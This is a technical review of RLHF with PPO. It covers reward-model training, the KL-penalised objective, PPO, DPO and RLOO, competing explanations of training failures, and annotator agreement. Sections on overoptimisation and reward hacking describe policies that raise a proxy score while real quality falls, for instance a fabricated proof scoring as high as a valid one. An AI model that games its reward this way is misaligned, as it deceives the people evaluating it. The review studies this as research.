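# PPO-based RLHF: training instability and how well reward models represent human preference

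## How human comparisons become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Pretraining teaches the model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in internet text, but a likely continuation is often not an answer that anyone wants. For most tasks nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but people can usually pick the better of two. In the classical version of RLHF, annotators compare many pairs of responses and record which response in each pair is better. A network called the reward model then learns to predict their choices by giving each response a single score. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher.

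Critics say that a reward model can predict the recorded choices well and still misrepresent what people want. They also say that PPO is hard to run, because training can collapse or the same recipe can give different results when different people use it. Each complaint concerns particular steps in a fairly long calculation, so we describe the calculation first.

The method was first used to train agents on simulated robotics tasks and Atari games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed people pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, and trained agents on their choices using two forerunners of PPO. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions, and about an hour of it was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues,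 2019) applied the method to language models, using PPO. It took 5,000 comparisons to change the style of a story's continuation, but models trained on 60,000 comparisons of summaries mostly copied whole sentences from the source. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) supervised annotators much more closely. People preferred its 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only been trained to imitate human summaries. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to a wide range of instructions. Annotators preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter version of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

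People now use "RLHF" for several overlapping methods (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Some of these, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), train on comparisons without a separate reward model. The complaints about training instability and about how well reward models represent human preference are mainly about the older, narrower method, which trains a separate reward model and then applies PPO.

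### From a choice to a score

Take one prompt, two responses A and B, and an annotator who picks A. To learn from this choice, a reward model needs some assumption about how quality leads to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response a score $r$ and sets the probability that A wins at

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

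The difference between two outputs' scores is the log odds that a person prefers the first to the second. Christiano and colleagues point out that Elo ratings in chess work the same way, since the difference between two players' ratings estimates how often one beats the other.

Training the reward model means finding scores under which the recorded choices were likely. For each comparison the loss is

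$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}),$$

averaged over the whole dataset. Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.2. The difference is 1, the predicted probability that an annotator picks A is 0.73, and the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. Had the annotator picked B, the loss would have been 1.31. (Equal scores give 0.69 whichever response wins.) The push that a comparison exerts on the score difference equals one minus the probability of the recorded choice, so this pair pushes with strength 0.27 if the annotator picked A and 0.73 if the annotator picked B. Surprising choices move the reward model most, and some surprising choices are simply slips. Christiano and colleagues allowed for slips by assuming a 10% chance that the person had answered at random. The losses that Stiennon and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues print for language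 models contain no such allowance.

Adding 5 to both scores makes them 6.2 and 5.2, but the difference is still 1, so neither the prediction nor the loss changes. Scores therefore have meaning only as differences. Every comparison is between two responses to the same prompt, so adding 5 to all the scores for one prompt and subtracting 3 from all the scores for another would fit the data equally well. This means the comparisons don't guarantee that a response with a score of 2 on one prompt is better than a response with a score of 1 on another. Researchers fix the overall level by convention. Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero, and Ouyang and colleagues did the same with the annotators' demonstrations.

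Doubling both scores, by contrast, increases their difference from 1 to 2, and the higher-scoring response's predicted probability of being chosen rises to 0.88. The data therefore constrain the scale of the scores, provided that Bradley-Terry correctly describes how choices depend on quality. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) stresses that this is an assumption. It depends on a larger assumption, that a single number per response can represent what the user wants. If half the annotators reliably favour A and half reliably favour B, the best-fitting scores are equal, as they would be if no annotator had a preference.

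The reward model is a converted language model. Developers usually start from a model that has already learned to imitate human demonstrations (the supervised fine-tuning stage) and replace its last layer, which outputs next-token probabilities, with one that outputs a single number. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) openly reproduced the summarisation system of Stiennon and colleagues and read this number only at the token that marks the end of the text. The layer also produces a number at every earlier token, and these were almost always negative. In one example they range from about −7 to 0.24 before the final 0.65. The loss applies only to the final number, so the reward model scores the whole response and provides no usable scores for its parts.

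Annotators also usually produce several comparisons at once. Ouyang and colleagues had them rank between four and nine responses to each prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs. When they shuffled the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, because each response appeared in several pairs. Keeping all the pairs from one prompt together in a batch prevented the overfitting.

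### The objective and its exact solution

For the next stage it helps to see the language model as a policy, a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. One could train it to raise its expected score and do nothing else, but Ziegler and colleagues warn that this leads to incoherent text. All the language-model systems above therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. The policy $\pi$ is to maximise

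$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the response. The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of $\log(\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x))$. It is zero when the two distributions agree, and its unit is the nat. A policy whose every response is $e$ (about 2.7) times as likely under the policy as under the reference model stands at one nat.

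According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty stops the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps its responses close to those the reward model was trained on. In the story task of Ziegler and colleagues, the annotators judged only style, so the penalty also had to keep the text coherent and relevant. The coefficient $\beta$ is usually small. Stiennon and colleagues used 0.05 for summaries, and Ziegler and colleagues used 0.1 and 0.03 on their two summarisation datasets.

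This objective has an exact solution, which is unusual in deep learning:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

In words, take the reference model's probability for each response, multiply it by the exponential of reward over $\beta$, and divide by a constant $Z$ so that the probabilities add up to one. The proof is short. Solve the equation for $r$, substitute the result into the objective, and the objective becomes

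$$\beta\log Z \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is never positive and reaches zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) gives the argument with $\beta$ set to 1, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats it with $\beta$ included. Both interpret the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. The scores' arbitrary level does not affect $\pi^*$, since adding 5 to every score for a prompt multiplies every weight by the same factor, and dividing by $Z$ cancels it.

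The size of $\beta$ strongly affects the optimal policy. Suppose the reference model gives A and B from the earlier pair equal probability, with scores still at 1.2 and 0.2. With $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy produces A 73% of the time, which matches the annotators' predicted choices. With $\beta = 0.5$, it produces A 88% of the time. With $\beta = 0.05$, Stiennon's setting, the odds in favour of A are $e^{20}$ to one, or about 485 million to one. The policy then almost never produces B, even though annotators are predicted to choose B more than a quarter of the time. The quality of the optimal policy at a small $\beta$ therefore depends on whether fairly small differences in score are accurate.

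In practice, PPO does not fully reach the optimal policy. Ziegler and colleagues tested this using a known reward, a classifier that scored how positive a text was. They estimated the optimum by drawing many continuations from the reference model and reweighting them by the formula for the optimal policy. After two million training episodes, PPO still earned clearly less reward than the optimum at the same KL divergence, and longer training closed most of the gap. The result of a PPO run therefore depends on how closely it approaches the optimum as well as on the objective.

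### Best-of-n

There is a way to use a reward model that involves no further training. Sample $n$ responses from the reference model, score them all, keep the highest and throw the rest away. This is best-of-n, and it too has a KL divergence from the reference model, for which the literature uses a simple formula:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The KL divergence of best-of-$n$ sampling from the reference model can be derived from each response's rank $u$, the share of the reference model's output that scores no higher. An ordinary sample's rank is uniform between 0 and 1, while the rank of the best of $n$ samples has density $n u^{n-1}$. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of that density over best-of-$n$ samples, $\log n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u]$. The average of $\log u$ for the largest of $n$ uniform draws is $-1/n$, so the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$.

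The formula for best-of-n's KL divergence from the reference model gives 0.64 nats for $n = 4$, 3.17 for $n = 64$ and 5.91 for $n = 1000$. The divergence grows so slowly that reaching 10 nats, the distance Ziegler and colleagues set for PPO on their sentiment task, would take about 60,000 samples per prompt. Best-of-n stays near the reference model because moving further requires too many samples.

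Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is strictly an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with only two possible outputs, equally likely, one better than the other. The KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large $n$ grows, while the formula increases without limit. The derivation above fails here because it ignores ties, and with two outputs nearly every sample is a repeat. If no response has a probability above $\delta$, the error is at most $2n(n-1)\delta$. For a paragraph of free text, $\delta$ is tiny and the formula is accurate at ordinary values of $n$, but it is far off for a yes-or-no question.

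Best-of-n helps separate reward model errors from PPO instability because it has no gradient updates that could diverge. If people like the selected responses less and less as $n$ grows, the problem must be in the reward model's scores.

### One step of PPO

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues designed PPO for simulated robots and video games, where an agent takes one action after another (*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, 2017). Researchers apply it to text by treating each token as an action. In the description by Chaudhari and colleagues, the model chooses the next token from a vocabulary of perhaps 32,000, and the state is the prompt plus everything written so far.

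Each step begins by sampling responses from the current policy to a batch of prompts (512 for Stiennon's smaller model). These data are on-policy, meaning that they come from the model being trained, not from another model or an earlier version. The reward model then scores each finished response.

The KL penalty then adjusts the reward for each token. If the policy gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the reference model gave it 0.25, the log ratio is 0.69, and at $\beta = 0.05$ the adjustment is −0.035. The adjustment is a small bonus if the reference model gave the token a higher probability than the policy did. Only the last token also receives the reward model's score, so in a 48-token summary, the first 47 tokens receive only these small adjustments and no direct reward based on human preferences.

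Which of the 48 tokens earned the score? PPO's answer is an estimate of each token's advantage: how much better things went after that token than one would have expected before it. The expectation comes from a further network, the value network, which predicts from the prompt and the text so far how much reward is still to come. Write $V(s_t)$ for its prediction before token $t$ and $r_t$ for the token's own reward. The surprise at that token is

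$$\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

If the prediction was 0.40 before the token in the example and 0.70 after it, the surprise is −0.035 + 0.70 − 0.40, or 0.265. The advantage adds up the surprises from this token onward, with weights that shrink:

$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023) explains the choice of $\lambda$ as a trade-off between bias and noise. At $\lambda = 0$, the estimate uses only the immediate surprise, so any error in the value network biases it directly. At $\lambda = 1$, the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the reward that followed minus the prediction at the current token, which is free of that bias but very noisy. Stiennon and colleagues used 0.95. At that value, a surprise at the last token of a 48-token summary reaches the first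 token with a weight of only 0.09, so credit for a good opening has to come mostly through the value network's predictions, which therefore need to be accurate. The value network learns alongside the policy by reducing the squared gap between its prediction and the reward that followed.

The last part of the step changes the policy. PPO makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely, within a limit. Let $\rho$ be the token's probability under the policy as it now stands, divided by its probability when the batch was fresh. PPO maximises the average of

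$$\min\big(\rho\,\hat A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A\big),$$

with $\epsilon$ typically at 0.2, so that the clipped ratio stays between 0.8 and 1.2. Take a token with an advantage of +1 whose ratio has already reached 1.5. The unclipped term is 1.5, the clipped term is 1.2, and the minimum is 1.2. Raising the probability further leaves the value at 1.2, so the gradient for this token is zero and the push stops. With an advantage of −1 at the same ratio the terms are −1.5 and −1.2. The minimum is now −1.5, the unclipped one, and the gradient still works to bring the probability down. As Schulman and colleagues put it, the objective ignores a change in the ratio only when the change would make the objective look better.

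The clip has no effect at first, because every ratio starts at 1. It can take effect as the algorithm makes repeated passes over the same batch, four in Stiennon's runs. Huang and colleagues turn off dropout, which disables random parts of a network during training. With dropout on, the same weights give a different probability each time, so the ratios no longer start at 1.

The clip and the KL penalty are easy to confuse. The clip limits how much the policy changes from its recent version in a single update, while the KL penalty limits its total drift from the frozen reference model. Even with clipping, many small updates can add up to a large change from the starting policy.

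Schulman and colleagues tested how much the clip matters by running PPO with and without it on seven simulated robot tasks, with three random seeds for each. They scored the results on a scale where 0 is a policy that acts at random and 1 is the best result. The average score was 0.82 with $\epsilon = 0.2$, 0.76 with 0.1, and 0.70 with 0.3. With neither a clip nor any other limit, it was −0.39. The clipped formula is still the standard starting point for language models. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026), which proposes to do without the clip, presents the formula in the same form.

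Altogether a PPO run involves four networks.

| Network | What it does | Usual starting point | Changes during PPO? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Writes the responses | Model after supervised fine-tuning | Yes |
| Reference model | Supplies the probabilities for the KL penalty | The same model, frozen | No |
| Reward model | Scores each finished response | Already trained on annotators' comparisons | No |
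| Value network | Predicts the reward still to come | A copy of the reward model | Yes |

The policy and the value network could share weights, but Stiennon and colleagues kept them separate because early updates to a shared network can damage what the policy learned in pretraining. Separate networks need more memory and lead to some compromises. Ouyang and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model even for their 175-billion-parameter policy, partly to save computation and partly because training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable, which made it a poor starting point for the value network.

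### Overoptimisation, instability and inconsistency

RLHF training can fail in different ways that look similar at first. Overoptimisation is the stage at which the proxy reward, the score that training raises, keeps rising while the true quality of the responses falls. Stiennon and colleagues observed this in an early study, in which they trained a series of policies against one reward model with weaker and weaker KL penalties and had annotators judge the summaries. Quality first improved and then fell, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. Every update may have worked as designed, and a better optimiser would only have reached the same result sooner.

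Instability is a failure of the optimisation itself, such as diverging updates or a sudden collapse, and it can happen even when the reward is correct. The −0.39 score in the robot experiments is an example. The simulator supplied the reward, so the failure could not have come from a faulty learned model of human preference, yet on one task the unclipped algorithm finished far below a policy that moved at random.

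Inconsistency means different outcomes from nominally the same method, across random seeds, implementations or studies. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same $\beta$ but different seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments, they added a controller that adjusted $\beta$ by at most 2% at a time until the policy reached a chosen KL divergence. Each of the original runs could still have been stable, training smoothly to a different KL divergence.

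The literature does not always distinguish PPO instability from overoptimisation. Zheng and colleagues present "pattern collapse" together with the instability of PPO. In their runs, the training loss converged steadily and the reward rose, but human and GPT-4 judges saw no matching improvement, and the responses grew longer and more predictable. This is overoptimisation by the definition above, although most of the remedies they tested were changes to PPO.

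## Four accounts of what goes wrong

Researchers who think PPO-based RLHF often disappoints disagree about which part to fix. Some blame the reward model, some the PPO loop, and some the way people have implemented and tuned PPO. Others think critics hold the reward model to the wrong standard.

### The reward model is at fault

Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divide the method's problems into tractable ones, which better technique could solve within RLHF, and fundamental ones, which require a method that is no longer RLHF. They acknowledge that the distinction is not sharp, but they classify four of the reward model's five problems as fundamental.

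Part of their case is that comparisons record which response won but not by how much. Suppose type A responses always look worth 1 to an annotator. Type B responses look worth 10 on 40% of occasions and 0 on the other 60%, when the annotator overlooks their merits. On average B looks worth 4, yet A wins 60% of the comparisons. A reward model that fits these choices perfectly scores A above B by log 1.5, or about 0.41. At a small $\beta$, even that gap can lead the optimal policy to write A almost every time, with no error in fitting or optimisation.

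Even when the annotations are correct, the reward model can learn the wrong thing, because many different reward functions fit the same comparisons. If confident answers in the data are usually also the correct ones, a reward model that scores confidence fits about as well as one that scores correctness. Their scores diverge only on responses unlike those in the data. According to Casper and colleagues, the reward model is typically inaccurate there, and this is "precisely where the policy will learn to go".

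If each score is the sum of true quality and an independent error, both normally distributed with equal variance, then among responses selected for high scores, error accounts on average for half of the score above the mean. Quality still rises, but half as fast as the score. For quality to fall, the errors must become larger or more systematic as the policy moves away from the training data, which the critics expect.

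Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, generalise the complaint into a hypothesis. What people want depends on many features of a response, but an evaluator compresses those features into one number. Different behaviours, such as giving a valid proof and giving a fabricated one, therefore receive the same score, and optimisation favours whichever is easier to produce. On this view, reward hacking, which means raising the score while defeating its purpose, is an inevitable result of optimising a compressed signal rather than an algorithmic error. They apply the same hypothesis to DPO and to automatic checks such as unit tests. Their argument gives good reason to expect blind spots, but no way to predict how far a policy can move before it reaches one.

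*The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) describes the same problem as "objective mismatch", a term from model-based reinforcement learning. There, an agent learns to predict how its environment will respond and then uses those predictions to plan. Training makes the predictions accurate, but that doesn't guarantee good plans. RLHF can have a similar mismatch because its three stages have different goals. Developers train the reward model to agree with annotators, train the policy to raise the reward model's score, and judge the result with separate tests. Nothing in the mathematics ensures that a rising reward means an improving model, though practitioners commonly assume it does.

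Lambert and Calandra note that teams often spend extra computation looking for "stable" runs in which the reward keeps rising. This search selects for policies that satisfy the reward model, which makes a mismatch more likely, so fixing PPO alone may not fix RLHF.

### The PPO loop is at fault

For another group of researchers, the trouble lies in running so much machinery on what is really a simple problem. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective and solve it for the reward:

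$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The reward is now a statement about the policy's own probabilities. The troublesome term $Z$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from another's, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only such differences. Putting this expression into the reward model's loss gives a loss for the policy itself:

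$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_{\text{chosen}}|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{chosen}}|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_{\text{rejected}}|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{rejected}}|x)}\right).$$

This is DPO. At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose the policy then makes the chosen response twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely. At $\beta = 0.1$ the difference in the brackets is 0.14 and the loss falls to 0.63. Training needs no sampling, value network or separate reward model. If PPO only approximates a solution that ordinary supervised training can fit directly, its instability is a drawback with no offsetting benefit.

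Rafailov and colleagues also attribute that instability to noisy updates. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO raise the probability of each sampled response in proportion to its reward. Adding a constant to every reward makes these updates noisier without changing the best policy. For example, two responses that score 6.2 and 5.2 both get a strong upward push, and the policy learns to favor the better one only over many samples. Subtracting 5.7 from each score changes the pushes to +0.5 and −0.5. In their analysis, the quantity to subtract is $\beta \log Z$, but computing it requires a sum over every possible response. PPO can use its value network as a substitute, but that network may also be hard to train.

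Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, keep reinforcement learning but drop most of PPO. They argue that PPO's safeguards suit agents that start from scratch, which a single large update can ruin. A language model starts from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, and at each step it puts most of its probability on a few tokens. The reward model scores only the finished response, and adding a token only lengthens the text, so one can treat the whole response as a single action with a single reward (a bandit problem). This removes the need to estimate the value of partial responses.

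Their preferred method, REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), samples several responses to a prompt and calculates each one's advantage by subtracting the average reward of the others from its own. If four responses have rewards of 1.2, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, the first has an advantage of +0.8 because the other three average 0.4. The rest have advantages of 0, −0.27 and −0.53. RLOO uses these advantages instead of a value network's estimates, and it does not use PPO's clipping.

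The two arguments against PPO partly conflict. Rafailov and colleagues worry that noisy gradients make reinforcement learning unstable. Ahmadian and colleagues think noise is a minor concern for a pretrained model, and they object to the bias PPO introduces to reduce it. If Ahmadian and colleagues are right, the case for abandoning reinforcement learning is weaker than the case for abandoning PPO. Neither group claims to have fixed the reward model's errors. Rafailov and colleagues leave open how overoptimisation appears under DPO, and Ahmadian and colleagues state that they did not study overoptimisation.

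### The implementation is at fault

PPO's defenders reply that many people have judged the algorithm by faulty implementations. Huang and colleagues attribute the difficulty of reproducing OpenAI's results partly to small details that affect stability, and partly to slow runs and outputs that are hard to evaluate. One of their examples involves padding, which programs add to short texts to bring them to a common length. Many programs use the end-of-text token as padding. Supervised fine-tuning ignores padding, so it ignores the end-of-text token too, and the model never learns to stop. A separate padding token fixes the problem, but someone who saw only the rambling summaries might blame PPO or a reward model that favors long outputs.

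Zheng and colleagues argue that the most important details are the constraints that stop the policy from moving too far or too fast. They combine the settings that worked best for them in a version of PPO called PPO-max. They also advise developers to monitor the KL divergence, the length of responses and how predictable the text has become, as well as the reward and the training loss.

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, ask why DPO often led on academic benchmarks when the most successful products of the time, ChatGPT and Claude, were trained with a reward model and PPO. They argue that academic implementations of PPO lacked three techniques. The first is rescaling the advantages in each batch to a standard mean and spread. The second is using much larger batches, which average out more of the noise. The third is letting the reference model slowly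 follow the policy, so that the KL penalty doesn't hold the policy close to its starting point.

A moving reference model, however, changes the objective, because the policy can move further from the original model at the same penalty. A PPO run that improves for this reason has a looser constraint as well as better engineering, and the looser constraint also makes it easier for the policy to reach outputs that the reward model scores wrongly.

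Xu and colleagues also argue that DPO lacks a useful constraint that PPO has. They prove that any policy PPO can find by optimising a reward model fitted to the comparisons also minimises DPO's loss, but that some policies that minimise DPO's loss can't be found by PPO. In a simple example, the reference model gives three possible responses probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the only comparison prefers the first to the second. DPO's loss depends only on the ratio of the probabilities the policy gives those two. A policy that writes the first response 10% of the time, the second never and the third 90% of the time therefore minimises the loss, even though nobody has judged the third. PPO's KL penalty forbids this policy because the reference model never writes the third response. Real language models give almost nothing a probability of exactly zero, so in practice the penalty discourages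 such drift but doesn't rule it out.

The implementation account is hard to disprove because almost any PPO failure can be blamed on a missing detail. To be testable, it needs a written recipe that other teams can apply to new tasks without more tuning.

### Faithfulness is the wrong test

The remaining account questions what a reward model is for. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, point out that accuracy depends only on the order in which a reward model ranks responses. Policy-gradient training also depends on how far apart the scores are, and only among responses that the policy actually writes. The relevant quantity is the reward variance,

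$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big],$$

or half the average squared gap between the scores of two responses drawn from the policy. A reward model can rank everything correctly and still spend nearly all its range on responses that the policy almost never produces. The policy's own responses then score nearly alike, and training has little to work with. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to gain a fixed amount of reward has a lower bound that grows as the variance to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 multiplies this minimum time by ten. (Multiplying every score by a constant also changes the variance, so they compare reward models on a common scale.)

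One proof shows that a reward model can rank every pair of responses correctly and still train the policy arbitrarily slowly. The same proof includes a reward model that ranks almost every pair wrongly but trains the policy fast, because it scores one good response far above all the others. The best reward model for one policy may therefore be useless for another that never produces that response. A leaderboard that ranks reward models without reference to any policy can't capture this dependence.

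Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, go further and argue that some errors help. In the simplest version of their setting, the policy's tendency to write a response grows at a rate equal to the response's probability times its advantage (its reward minus the average reward). Suppose a policy writes a poor response (true reward 0) 69% of the time, a mediocre one (0.5) 30% of the time and an excellent one (1) 1% of the time. The average reward is 0.16. The tendency to write the mediocre response grows at 0.30 × 0.34, or 0.10, and the tendency to write the excellent one at 0.01 × 0.84, or 0.008, so the policy moves towards the mediocre response and may stay there for a long time. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre response 0, the average drops to 0.01, the tendency to write that response starts to fall, and only the tendency to write the excellent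 one grows. Other errors, such as a wrong score for a response the policy hardly ever writes, do no harm.

Both papers rely on simplified policies for their strongest results and assume exact gradients, which real training only estimates from samples. Razin and colleagues accept that reward hacking can set in if training continues for long enough, so their argument covers only short runs. It also does not extend to best-of-n, which uses only the ranking, because they show that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal there. Both papers measure errors against a true reward that they assume exists, so neither addresses the objection that no single function represents what people want.

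### Where the accounts are compatible

Much of the disagreement disappears if we distinguish the best policy a reward model allows from how close a given run comes to it. Zheng and colleagues, who defend PPO, say that the reward model's quality limits how good the policy can be, and that accuracy alone is not enough to judge that quality. Casper and colleagues, who blame the reward model, consider the difficulty of optimising policies tractable. Xu and colleagues attribute misspecified rewards to the narrow range of the preference data and argue that this also affects DPO. These views are compatible. A developer might have both a flawed reward model and a badly tuned PPO implementation, and fixing the implementation could expose the reward model's flaws sooner.

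Some conflicts remain. Lambert and Calandra warn that a good reward model may not be the one whose score is easiest to raise, whereas Razin and colleagues count ease of optimisation as part of being good. Most likely, a reward model needs both to represent preferences well and to be easy to optimise, and the balance depends on the length of the run. Ahmadian and colleagues report that simpler methods beat PPO, while Xu and colleagues report that PPO beats DPO. This conflict is harder to settle by argument because both results depend on how good each team's version of PPO was.

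The table sets out the questions on which the accounts part. A dash means that an account makes no distinct prediction.

| Disputed question | Reward model at fault | PPO loop at fault | Implementation at fault | Faithfulness the wrong test | What would count against the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can one score represent what people want? | No: it loses strength of preference and hides disagreement | – (DPO makes the same assumption) | – | Assumes that a true reward exists | *Reward model:* one score predicts what diverse users endorse on reflection. *Faithfulness:* large groups reliably want opposite things |
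| Does held-out accuracy carry over to the policy's own responses? | No: it falls as the policy moves | – | Only where the preference data cover them | It need not, if the errors are harmless ones | *Reward model:* accuracy holds steady as the policy moves. *Implementation:* wider coverage makes no difference. *Faithfulness:* every loss of accuracy harms the policy |
| What happens to true quality as optimisation continues? | It rises, then falls, whichever optimiser is used | – (left open) | It rises for longer under the right constraints | It rises over a limited distance | *Reward model:* quality keeps rising under strong optimisation. *Implementation:* constraints do not delay the fall. *Faithfulness:* quality falls almost at once |
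| Does a more accurate reward model yield a better policy? | Generally, and above all on long runs | – | It raises the upper bound | Not reliably: it depends on the policy and the length of the run | *Reward model, implementation:* accuracy gains never improve long runs. *Faithfulness:* accuracy alone predicts results for every policy |
| Why do PPO runs collapse? | Often through overoptimisation mistaken for instability | Noisy gradients, a hard-to-train value network, sensitive settings | Missing details and weak constraints | – (low variance explains slow runs, not collapse) | *Reward model:* most collapses also occur with a correct reward. *PPO loop:* one recipe works across seeds and tasks. *Implementation:* the full recipe still collapses |
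| What changes without PPO or the separate reward model? | Training is simpler, but preference errors remain | Quality holds or improves, with fewer failures | Quality falls short of well-tuned PPO | The best reward model may change with the algorithm | *Reward model:* overoptimisation disappears under DPO. *PPO loop:* well-tuned PPO wins on equal terms. *Implementation:* simpler methods match it. *Faithfulness:* one reward model is best for every algorithm |
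| How much do fresh annotations help? | They postpone the errors without ending them | For DPO, a fixed dataset can be enough | They help by widening coverage | Most when they separate responses the current policy writes | *Reward model:* quality keeps rising with each round. *PPO loop:* DPO on fixed data falls far behind. *Implementation:* wider coverage adds nothing. *Faithfulness:* on-policy comparisons help no more than others |

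## Whose preference the annotations record

A reward model can match the choices that the hired annotators recorded, or the choices that other people would make, including the users who will read the answers. It can also match people's considered judgement, meaning what they would conclude if they checked the facts, took their time and saw how the advice turned out. The training loss measures only how well the model fits the recorded choices.

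Ouyang and colleagues report that about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, compared the responses used to train InstructGPT. OpenAI's researchers wrote the contractors' instructions and settled edge cases in a shared chat room. The prompts came mainly from customers, whom OpenAI admitted for most of the project from a waitlist that began with its own employees. The annotators had to guess what each prompt's author wanted. When aims conflicted, they put helpfulness first when labeling training data but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, so the same person could have made opposite choices on the same pair of responses at different stages.

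### Agreement and the ceiling on accuracy

InstructGPT's training annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A separate group, who produced no training data and took no screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. Agreement was lower for HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of comparisons between chatbot replies. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that Anthropic's researchers and crowd workers agreed on only about 63% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected if both chose at random.

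These rates limit how accurate a reward model can be. Suppose annotators choose independently, and a share $p$ of them would pick the more popular response in a pair. Two annotators then agree with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2,$$

while a reward model that always ranks the popular response higher matches a new annotation with probability $p$. If every pair is equally contested, 72.6% agreement implies a $p$ of about 0.84. But the disagreement could also be concentrated. If annotators are unanimous on 45% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, they again agree about 73% of the time, and now no reward model can do better than 73%. So the ceiling on held-out accuracy lies somewhere between 73% and 84%.

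Ouyang and colleagues divided their annotators into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. Accuracy was 72.4% for annotators whose choices were in the training data and 69.6% for the group left out. The gap of about three points suggests that the reward models had learned preferences the annotators shared, although all five groups were hired through the same process. Without several annotations per pair, it is impossible to tell whether 72.4% is close to the highest achievable accuracy or 11 points below it. Most pairs were annotated only once to save money.

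Anthropic's 63% agreement rate is between its researchers and crowd workers, so the disagreements may reflect both careless mistakes and different standards. A reward model that reproduced each crowd worker's choices exactly would match the researchers on only 63% of pairs. A model that learned the majority view among crowd workers might do somewhat better, because individual mistakes would cancel out.

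### The pairs that reward models get "wrong"

Wang and colleagues looked for the doubtful annotations in HH-RLHF. They trained ten reward models on the same comparisons, in a different order for each model. For every pair, they subtracted the rejected response's score from the score of the response the annotator chose, then averaged the difference over the ten models. They call this average the preference strength. It was negative for about a quarter of the training pairs, meaning that on average the models scored the rejected response higher even though they had been trained on the opposite label.

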